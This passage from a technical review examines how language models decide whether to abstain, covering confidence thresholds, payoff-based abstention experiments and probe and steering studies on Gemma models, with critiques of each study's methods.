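- The retrieval score was the similarity between the question and the most relevant Wikipedia summary that a search returned. It was meant to capture how easy the relevant knowledge is to find.
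- Question embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The researchers reduced each question's list to ten numbers.

They compared these using pseudo-R², which is 0 if a regression predicts no better than the average abstention rate and 1 if it predicts perfectly. Pseudo-R² was 0.106 for confidence alone, 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for the embeddings and 0.005 for the retrieval score. In a regression that included all the predictors, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other predictor.

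Two of the measures compared with confidence were weak. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, which were all given a retrieval score of zero, and the ten numbers kept only 23% of the variation in the embeddings. Difficulty is the fairest comparison because it comes from GPT-4o's own record on each question. Confidence predicted abstention better than difficulty did, which is good evidence that the model wasn't just avoiding hard questions. For Gemma, difficulty still helped to predict abstention after the researchers accounted for confidence, but they used GPT-4o's difficulty scores.

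Verbal confidence was a much stronger competitor. For GPT-4o, adding token probability to the regression with the three rivals raised pseudo-R² from 0.044 to 0.153, and adding verbal confidence instead raised it to 0.148. Adding both raised it to 0.215, so each signal contributed something the other lacked. In Gemma, verbal confidence was clearly the better predictor.

GPT-4o's verbal confidence did this with an AUROC for correctness of only 0.546, so the March study found much the same pattern as the June study. But the fitted threshold applies only to token probability. If the model also uses whatever its verbal rating reflects, its real cut-off is not a single value of token probability.

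### Telling a model which threshold to use

Kumaran and colleagues next gave the models an explicit confidence threshold. They prompted each model to choose an answer and privately rate, from 0 to 100, the chance that an all-knowing model would judge it correct. If the rating was above the threshold, the model had to output its answer. If it was below, the model had to output 5, the option to "seek the advice of an oracle LLM". The researchers used thresholds from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10, on the same 1,000 questions.

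GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the threshold. Adding the model's earlier token probability to a regression that already contained the stated threshold raised pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

The fitted rule gives the stated threshold at which GPT-4o is evenly split between answering and abstaining:

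$$\text{evenly split at} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstains half the time when the prompt sets the threshold at 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%. A model that followed the instruction would answer at every threshold below 80%. With a policy temperature of 31 points, GPT-4o would abstain about 75% of the time if the prompt set the threshold at 80%.

The multiplier of 1.80 means that GPT-4o responded too little to the stated threshold. Raising that threshold by 10 points raised the confidence GPT-4o required to answer by only 5.6 points. Even at a stated threshold of zero, where it should answer everything, the fitted rule predicts that it would abstain more often than not when its confidence is below 54%.

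The researchers suggest that GPT-4o treats errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. A simpler explanation is that option 5 lets the model consult an all-knowing oracle without penalty. A model aiming to get the user a correct answer would choose that option every time. Replacing the oracle with "I don't know" would show how much of the model's caution comes from having an oracle available.

The rule has the same form for the other models:

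| Model | Multiplier | Constant | Evenly split at 80% confidence, hardest questions | Same, average question | Policy temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | about 43% | 31 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | about 62% | 17 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | about 96% | 39 points |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | about 70% | 29 points |

The paper reports the figures for the hardest questions as if they applied generally. Its regressions also include a difficulty term, but the reported figures omit it. This amounts to setting difficulty to zero, the value for a question that GPT-4o never gets right. The column for an average question restores the term. This makes little difference for GPT-4o and Qwen but a lot for DeepSeek, which the paper describes as close to ideal. On an average question, DeepSeek at 80% confidence leans towards answering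 even when the prompt sets a 90% threshold.

Gemma's row depends on an unusual prompt. With GPT-4o's wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%, and the stated threshold had no significant effect. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of the researchers' 20 paraphrases produced more than 80% abstention, and the one they chose produced 100%. Gemma can therefore respond to a stated threshold, but an experimenter who tried only GPT-4o's wording would have concluded that it couldn't.

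Anyone who repeats this test should measure confidence in a separate run from the decision. When the researchers took GPT-4o's confidence from the same output as its decision, that confidence predicted abstention almost perfectly, and the stated threshold seemed to hardly matter. They interpret this as a sign that the instruction had already influenced confidence. But much of the effect is arithmetic, since the five options' probabilities add up to 100% and the four answers must lose probability whenever option 5 (abstaining) gains it.

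### The cut-off that payoffs imply

A prompt can give the model a confidence threshold for deciding when to abstain. A harder test is to state only what right and wrong answers are worth and let the model work out the threshold.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with confidence $c$ can expect $c - (1-c)\lambda$ points from answering. As with a loss-averse bettor, this is above zero when

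$$c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. The cut-off rises to 91% when the penalty is 10 times the reward, and to 99% when it is 100 times the reward.

The formula can also be used to calculate the penalty that a threshold implies. A threshold of 77% is rational if the penalty for an error is 3.3 times the reward for a correct answer, while Gemma's 38% fits a penalty of about 0.6 times the reward. The free-abstention prompt mentioned no payoffs, so these ratios describe how the models behaved but can't be used to judge whether they were wrong.

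Some experiments also pay for abstaining. If a right answer earns $a$, a wrong one loses $b$ and abstaining earns $g$, the cut-off is

$$c > \frac{b+g}{a+b}$$

Zong and colleagues used payoffs of 1, 1 and 0.4 in their main experiment, so their models should have answered when more than 70% confident. For these payoffs, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ would wrongly give 50%.

### Raising the penalty for errors

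*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, published in January 2026, introduced a test called RiskEval that uses the first of these payoff schemes, with penalties of up to 100. The models stated their confidence and decided whether to answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

Abstention barely changed as the penalty grew. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's average stated confidence was 51%, far below the 91% or more needed to justify answering. Its decisions matched the rational choice for its stated confidence only 19% of the time. GPT-5 mini's average confidence was 67%, and its decisions matched 26% of the time. Instructing the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

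The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the rational cut-off to their stated confidence. This improved the score of every model listed for Humanity's Last Exam. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and GPT-5 mini's from −0.537 to −0.087.

On these questions, the improvement is weaker evidence than they suggest for their claim that the models had useful information about their uncertainty but did not use it. All ten models still scored below zero on average after the correction, and a model that never answered would have scored zero. Most of the improvement could have come from answering less often.

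Stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, and so did the decisions. Readiness to commit apparently didn't change, so the flat ratings are not evidence that stated confidence leaves it out. Testing this requires a manipulation that changes how often a model commits.

### Paying for abstention

A reward for abstaining does change how often a model commits. Zong and colleagues tried many sets of payoffs on GPT-5 mini with the 14,267 obscure factual questions in PopQA. These are the results without the principles of honest assertion that they add in their full prompt:

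| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Rational cut-off | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | not mentioned | 0% | 88% |
| +1 | −1 | not mentioned | 50% | 85% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.2 | 60% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.6 | 80% | 68% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 90% | 65% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | about 43% |

(The last figure is not in the paper but follows from its error rates.)

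Mentioning a reward of 0.2 for abstaining lowered the share of questions answered from 85% to 69%. Quadrupling that reward should have raised the confidence needed to answer from 60% to 90%, but it lowered the share by only another 4 points. With the honesty principles included, the share didn't fall, going from 59% at a reward of 0.2 to 61% at 0.8. Multiplying the penalty by 100 had no effect either. GPT-5 mini seems to have responded mostly to whether abstaining earned a reward, and much less to the size of the reward.

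The reward still improved its choices about when to abstain. Zong and colleagues' measure of how well abstentions target errors, $J$, rose from 0.212 with no reward to 0.381 with a reward of 0.4. It was 0.444 with the full prompt.

Most of that improvement came from abstaining more. A model that withholds only 15% of its answers can't score much above 0.27 if more than half of its answers are wrong, even if every answer it withholds is wrong. The prompts got GPT-5 mini to withhold many more wrong answers, but the share of withheld answers that were wrong fell from about 89% without a reward to 86% with the reward and 80% with the principles.

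A fixed cut-off on stated confidence also did slightly better than the full prompt for GPT-5 mini, scoring 0.482 when it withheld the same number of answers. The full prompt did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.380 against 0.328) and for the small Llama 3 8B (0.490 against 0.275). For some models, then, it's better to have software decide whether to withhold an answer.

### Accepting contracts

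Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, judged models' decisions more favourably. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python code. A model that accepted gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, so it should have accepted whenever its chance of success was above 50%. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them.

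For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether it had succeeded. All of this stayed in its context for later contracts.

Every model overestimated its chances of success, and none fully corrected this after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also remained overconfident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of them. Its profits rose, although it became hardly any better at identifying which tasks it could do.

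Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, and that the estimates were the problem. They inferred each model's attitude to risk from its choices, and many of the larger models appeared risk-averse. Inferring risk attitudes this way makes the standard of rationality quite lenient, because when the payoffs never change, almost any steady cut-off is rational for someone with the right degree of caution. For example, a model that declined every contract it gave less than a 70% chance of success would count as risk-averse rather than mistaken.

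Decisions followed estimates in a sensible direction. But failure always cost $1, so the experiment can't show whether a model's confidence threshold would rise if failure cost $10.

### A score that covers every cut-off

A model's confidence may support good decisions at one cut-off and bad ones at another. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score that averages over all cut-offs. For each cut-off $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. With this penalty, the formula for the rational cut-off gives $t$.

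The scoring program answers whenever the stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$, and it does this for every $t$ from 0 to 1. Adding up the results gives a simple formula for each question:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one −1.40. At 99%, a right answer scores only slightly more, 0.99, but a wrong one scores −3.62.

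Honest ratings get the best score on average. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, a stated confidence of $s$ has an expected score of $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest when $s = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.34 for stating 70%, 0.27 for stating 45%, and 0.05 for stating 95%. Overstating confidence by 25 percentage points therefore lowers the expected score about four times as much as understating it by the same amount.

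All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested had negative scores on SimpleQA. A model that always stated zero confidence would score zero, so anyone using the models' confidence ratings across the full range of cut-offs would have done better to ignore the models. On a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and scored −5.06. An average that low requires near-total certainty about many wrong answers. Such scores depend heavily on how the experimenter handles ratings of 100%, because without an adjustment, a single wrong answer rated 100% would score minus infinity.

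In this test the model never decides whether to abstain. The score measures how useful its ratings would be to software that applied the rational rule. RiskEval found that models don't apply this rule themselves. An answer-then-abstain experiment could use the same payoffs at several values of $t$ and let the model decide. The difference between its score and the software's would measure how many points the model loses by not acting on its own ratings.

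### Why the results seem to conflict

The published conclusions conflict more than the data do. RiskEval reports that models ignore stakes, Zong and colleagues report that announced payoffs help, and Barkan and colleagues find that models' decisions are roughly rational.

Barkan and colleagues' contracts correspond to a penalty of 1 in RiskEval. RiskEval also found that models' decisions mostly agreed with their stated confidence at penalties of up to 5. When the cut-off is low, an overconfident model that accepts nearly everything is rational by its own estimates. The failures appeared at penalties of 10 or more, which Barkan and colleagues did not test.

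Zong and colleagues note that raising the penalty for errors had little effect in both their experiment and RiskEval. Their experiment differs in that it rewards abstaining. To a rational agent, that reward is interchangeable with a larger penalty for errors. Subtracting 0.4 from each of their main payoffs and multiplying by 5 turns +1, −1 and +0.4 into +3, −7 and 0, which leads to the same decisions. If a model abstains more with the first set than with the second, it is responding to how the prompt presents the stakes. The model may take any reward as a sign that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply, which would explain why the reward's size hardly mattered between 0.2 and 0.8. Abstaining may also have been easier because the model could still give its best guess afterward.

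The instructed thresholds in the March study had a stronger effect, perhaps because the prompt stated the cut-off outright. The arithmetic is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since several of RiskEval's models could easily work out $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The models may treat a threshold as an instruction and a penalty as background information. Gemma's results with 20 paraphrases also suggest that a flat response may be specific to one prompt.

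The studies used different models and questions, and none included the leading models of December 2026, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with how the prompts described the stakes. A cleaner comparison would give one model the same questions with the same rational cut-off, stated in three ways:

| Rational cut-off | As an instruction | As a penalty | As a reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
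| 70% | "Answer if you are more than 70% sure" | +3, −7, 0 | +1, −1, +0.4 |
| 90% | "Answer if you are more than 90% sure" | +1, −9, 0 | +1, −1, +0.8 |

The experimenter would collect answers and confidence ratings before mentioning any stakes. A model that correctly applied the payoffs would withhold about the same answers in all three columns, and more in the second row. If only the first column changed between rows, the model would be following instructions about confidence without accounting for the penalty for an error.

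## Reading and changing the model's internal state

Ratings, token probabilities and decisions are all outputs, and comparing them gives only indirect evidence of what produces them. If a model's parameters are public, an experimenter can also record its internal state between the prompt and the output, then alter that state to see whether the output changes. Researchers have done this for abstention in two Google models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

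These models represent each token of a prompt as a list of thousands of numbers, its *activation*, and update that list in about 60 steps called layers. At each layer, a token's activation can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. After the last layer, the final token's activation determines the probabilities for the next token.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something about a trial from one activation. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the activation just after an answer contains information about later abstention. The procedure is:

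1. Run the model on many questions and save the activation $h$ at one token and one layer.
2. Run the decision stage separately and label each saved activation "commit" or "abstain".
3. Fit a logistic regression to most of the questions.
4. Use it to predict the decisions on the remaining questions, and compute the AUROC.

The regression has the form

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

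where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, $w \cdot h$ is the weighted sum, and $b$ is a constant. The weights also define a direction: the further an activation lies along it, the more likely the probe considers abstention.

Testing a probe on new questions is essential because an activation often has more numbers than the experiment has questions. In that case, the probe can fit any training labels perfectly, even random ones.

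If the probe succeeds on new questions, a weighted sum can extract the information from the activation, but the model may not use that information.

### Activation steering

*Activation steering* tests for an effect on behaviour. The experimenter averages the activations from a group of high-confidence trials, subtracts the average from a group of low-confidence trials, and rescales the difference to a length of 1. This gives a direction $\hat{v}$. While the model processes a new question, the experimenter replaces the activation $h$ with

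$$h' = h + s\,\alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the activation, $\alpha$ is the size of the push as a fraction of that length, and $s$ is +1 to push towards high confidence or −1 to push towards low confidence. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the push is 3% as long as the activation.

If the model abstains more often after the push, the push caused the change. It is harder to establish what the push represents, because the two groups of trials may differ in more than confidence.

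### Changing how often Gemma 3 abstains

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 in their March study, where abstaining is option 5. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs a digit, and kept only trials where it then chose the correct answer. They ranked these trials by the margin between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining:

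$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_5$$

The researchers picked 25 trials from the 75 with the largest margins and 25 from the 75 with the smallest, balancing how often the model had chosen each option. The best answer had an average probability of 64% in the high-margin group and 29% in the low-margin group. Option 5 averaged 12% and 27%, respectively.

They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions, one layer at a time, with pushes of 1.5% to 6%. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Without steering, it abstained on about 28%.

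Steering had much less effect on how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. Its accuracy on the answers it gave was 59.2% when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93%. Assuming steering didn't change the answers themselves, about 51% of the additional answers Gemma withheld were correct. Steering therefore worked much like a change in the abstention threshold.

### Is it a confidence direction?

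In the low-margin trials, Gemma's best answer was barely ahead of option 5 (abstaining), so the direction separates trials where Gemma was clearly going to answer from trials where it nearly abstained. Some of the effect could therefore come from simply making Gemma more likely to output 5, especially as the researchers both built and applied the direction at the token where Gemma makes its choice.

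Kumaran and colleagues used the margin because they wanted the confidence signal that the model uses when it can abstain, and because researchers usually build a direction in the same context where they will apply it. Keeping only correct answers stopped the direction from reflecting accuracy, and balancing the options stopped it from favouring a particular digit. No trial in either group ended in abstention, so the direction is also not just the difference between answering and abstaining.

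These are good reasons to expect the direction to change abstention, but they give weaker support for calling it confidence. An experimenter could avoid this problem by building the direction from the run without option 5, because activations in that run can't reflect a tendency to choose that option.

### The mediation analysis

Kumaran and colleagues also investigated how steering affected abstention. It could have changed the model's confidence in its answers, or it could have changed the policy that turns a given level of confidence into a decision. They used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, with one such variable for each route:

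- **Confidence shift.** This is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in option 5's probability.
- **Policy shift.** The researchers fitted one curve relating the best answer's probability to abstention without steering, and another with steering. The policy shift is the difference between the curves at the probability observed on that trial.

They attribute 67% of the effect to the confidence shift and 26% to the policy shift. The figure for confidence was about 71% in further analyses that accounted for each question's difficulty.

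The confidence shift, however, is calculated partly from the probability of abstaining. Gemma outputs whichever option has the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when option 5 is more probable than the best answer. Suppose the best answer starts at 37% and option 5 at 25%, the averages without steering. If steering moves them to 30% and 32%, the margin falls from 12 points to −2, so the confidence shift is −14 points and Gemma abstains. The starting margin and the confidence shift are therefore enough to determine the decision.

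Any intervention that makes Gemma switch from an answer to option 5 must therefore produce a negative confidence shift. Suppose steering only gave option 5 a fixed bonus and didn't change how the model compared the four answers. That would ordinarily be called a change of policy, but the analysis would record a large confidence shift, because option 5 would gain probability and the answers would lose it.

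The 67% is thus poor evidence that steering worked by changing confidence. A better measure would leave out option 5, rescale the four answers' probabilities to add up to 100%, and check whether the best answer's share changed. The researchers rescale this way when they compare the runs with and without option 5, but not in the mediation analysis.

The two routes add up to 93% of the total effect, and the effect left over after accounting for both is 39%. The three shares sum to 132% because effects in a logistic regression need not add up to the total, as the paper acknowledges.

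### Information about abstention before the answer

The March study also used probes on activations from the run where Gemma could not abstain. At the last token before the answer, the probes explained 39% of the variance in Gemma's verbal confidence and 58% in its calibrated token probability. Adding either measure to the activations hardly improved predictions of the other. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the probes explained essentially none of the variance in either measure.

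Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state. The activations do contain information about both, but they can't have directly produced the verbal rating that the probe predicts. Gemma gave that rating later, in a separate call with a different prompt that included its answer.

The same activations helped predict whether Gemma would abstain in the later run with option 5. The AUROC was 0.77 after the researchers accounted for verbal confidence and token probability, and 0.75 after they also accounted for how the model had spread its probability over the four answers. So before Gemma had answered, and with no option to abstain, its activations contained information about abstention that neither confidence measure captured.

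This extra information was apparently not hidden knowledge of the right answer. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and the information it added to the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance.

### Why the position after the answer matters

The June study moved the probes to the token just after the answer, because *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* had found that this position helps produce the verbal rating. That earlier study examined whether a model computes its confidence only when prompted, or evaluates the answer beforehand and retrieves the result later.

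In the main experiments, the prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma 3's own answer, a line break, and a request for a confidence label, ending with a colon. Gemma then gave its rating. An activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the line break could not reflect the request. If Gemma computed its confidence only when asked, steering at the line break should have had no effect.

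Steering there changed the rating in both directions, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at later layers, 30 to 35, and steering at the token after the line break had no effect. This order is consistent with the model evaluating its answer right after giving it, then passing that evaluation to the position where it states the rating.

Swapping activations between trials gave more specific evidence. When the researchers replaced the line-break activation in a high-confidence trial with one from a low-confidence trial, Gemma's rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between trials with similar confidence, which controlled for the disruption of inserting an activation from another question.

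The researchers also blocked Gemma's access to its answer by replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other trials. This reduced the model's confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original activation at the line break partly recovered the rating, and replacing only that activation with an average partly disrupted ratings. The line break therefore seems to be one route by which an evaluation reaches the rating, but probably not the only one.

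Steering at the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating, but the March probes could predict ratings from the corresponding position, though on different questions. A probe can therefore detect information about confidence at a position where changing the activation does not change the rating.

### Predicting the decision before the decision prompt

For the June study, Kumaran gave Gemma 4 each SimpleQA question with its options and its earlier answer, and recorded the activation at the next token, a marker that ends the turn. Nothing in this prompt mentioned abstaining. He trained one probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether Gemma would withhold it in the decision stage, then did the same with Gemma 3:

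| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision probe, best AUROC | 0.94 (layer 38) | 0.95 (layer 32) |
| Three confidence signals combined, decision | about 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Correctness probe, best AUROC | about 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Three confidence signals combined, correctness | about 0.66 | 0.59 |

The three signals are the ten labels, the 0–100 rating and calibrated token probability. In Gemma 4, the activation predicts the decision whether to abstain considerably better than all three combined, but it predicts correctness no better than they do.

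The 0.30 advantage over the combined signals reported for Gemma 3 is hard to believe. The same paper reports that Gemma 3's labels alone predict its decisions with an AUROC of 0.79, so a combination that includes them should not score only 0.65. The real advantage is probably no more than about 0.16, closer to Gemma 4's.

Some gap between 0.94 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness is to be expected. The decision prompt repeats the question, the options and the answer, then adds the same instructions on every trial, and Gemma always outputs its most probable token. Everything that makes the decision differ between trials is therefore in the text Gemma has already read when Kumaran records the activation, so a probe could in principle predict the decision perfectly. Correctness also depends on facts about the world that Gemma may not know, so no probe could be expected to predict it equally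 well.

The result shows that Gemma's decision is nearly settled before it processes the instruction to decide, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Gemma could instead have evaluated the answer only once the prompt mentioned abstaining.

### What the control position leaves out

As a control, Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activation at the last token of the question. These probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.53. He concludes that the decision signal emerges mostly after the model has committed to its answer.

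The control position comes before both the options and the answer, so reading either could explain the rise from 0.68 to 0.94. The March study found a good deal of information about abstention in Gemma 3 between the options and the answer. The options are especially likely to matter with the cautionary prompt, since a mistake in them, such as "Michael" for "Michio", could make Gemma abstain and is detectable before it answers.

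Another probe, placed after the options and before the answer, would help distinguish between the two explanations. If its AUROC were already close to 0.94, answering would have added little.

### Are the two directions really separate?

Kumaran also measured the *cosine similarity* between the two probes' directions, one for correctness and one for the decision. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It was −0.01 in Gemma 4 and −0.025 in Gemma 3, so the two directions are almost exactly at right angles.

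Miao and Ungar (2026) independently report a similar separation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They found that signals for calibration and for verbal confidence are orthogonal in three open-weight models across four datasets. This supports the idea that a model's stated confidence and its accuracy have different internal sources, but it does not concern decisions to abstain.

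However, a cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles. Noise in the fitted weights also pulls the cosine towards zero, and a probe that reaches only 0.66 probably has noisy weights. Gemma 4 withheld 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones, so we already knew that its decisions had little to do with correctness. Testing how well the decision probe's scores on new questions predict correctness would be more informative.

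Kumaran also found that Gemma 4's activations form two distinct clusters along the decision direction, containing 84.3% and 15.7% of trials. These shares nearly match the 84.7% of answers that Gemma 4 committed to and the 15.3% it withheld, so he describes the internal signal as nearly categorical. But overfitting could create such clusters if he fitted the direction to the same trials that he then placed along it, because a probe with thousands of weights can separate any two groups among 2,000 trials. The AUROC of 0.94 doesn't have this problem because it was measured on questions left out of the fitting.

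### Steering with verbal confidence alone

Probes can't show that the state after the answer affects the decision, so Kumaran also steered Gemma 4. He built a verbal-confidence direction from the 100 trials with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest, and a token-probability direction in the same way. He took both from activations just after the answer, when the model had seen no mention of abstaining, so neither could include a tendency to choose an abstain option. This fixes the main weakness of the March direction.

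The two directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers he steered. To isolate the part specific to verbal confidence, he subtracted the overlap:

$$v_{\text{verbal only}} = v_{\text{verbal}} - (v_{\text{verbal}} \cdot \hat{v}_{\text{token}})\,\hat{v}_{\text{token}}$$

The term in brackets measures how far the verbal-confidence direction extends along the token-probability direction. Subtracting that portion leaves a direction at right angles to the token-probability direction. At a cosine of 0.4, the overlap accounts for 16% of the squared length ($0.4^2$), so most of the original direction remains. In Gemma 3, the cosine was about 0.80 and the overlap about 64%. Kumaran considered the remainder too hard to interpret and did not steer Gemma 3 this way.

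He applied the direction at the last token of the decision prompt, just before Gemma 4 outputs A or B, at 12% of the activation's length. Across layers 31 to 40, pushing the activation towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often on 200 new questions, while pushing it towards high confidence reduced abstention only slightly.

Kumaran attributes the weak effect to Gemma 4's low baseline abstention rate. At about 15%, the rate could fall by at most 15 points but could rise by 85. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that most of the evidence comes from increases in abstention. Selecting questions so that Gemma 4 abstains on about half of them would leave equal room for increases and decreases.

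Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. Both kinds of confidence can therefore influence whether the model abstains, which fits the earlier finding that each helps to predict abstention.

### What the steering doesn't test

Kumaran built the direction from the activation just after the answer but applied it at the end of the decision prompt. He explains that the earlier position helps produce verbal confidence, and that steering has to happen before the model outputs its decision. But the answer also appears in the decision prompt, well before the output, so he could have steered right after it there. The experiment shows that adding the direction at the end of the prompt can change a decision, but it doesn't show whether the activation after the answer normally does so.

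The activation swaps from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* would test this directly. An experimenter would take the activation after the answer from a trial where Gemma abstained, insert it at the same place in the decision prompt of a trial where Gemma committed, and check whether Gemma now abstained. Swaps between two trials where Gemma committed would be the control.

The steering also doesn't show that the verbal-confidence direction represents readiness to commit. Pushing the direction down would cause more abstention even if it instead represented Gemma's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Removing the token-probability direction doesn't rule this out, just as subtracting token probability from the ratings didn't, because token probability may not fully capture that estimate.

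Another gap is that neither Kumaran and colleagues in March nor Kumaran in June reports steering with random directions of the same length. Getting opposite effects from opposite pushes is not a substitute, because reversing a small push along almost any direction roughly reverses its effect. A meaningful direction should differ from a random one in the size of its effect. If 100 random pushes of 12% hardly changed Gemma 4's abstention rate, the effect of the verbal-confidence direction would be much more convincing. Random pushes of at most 6% would be unlikely to match the March effect of 59.5 percentage points, but the June effect is smaller and needed a stronger push.

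All the internal evidence about abstention comes from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, two models from the same family, answering SimpleQA questions with cautionary prompts. The abstract of *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also covers Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model, but that study is about confidence ratings, not decisions to abstain. Outside researchers cannot run any of these tests on GPT-4o, the main exception in the behavioural results, because OpenAI doesn't give them access to its activations.
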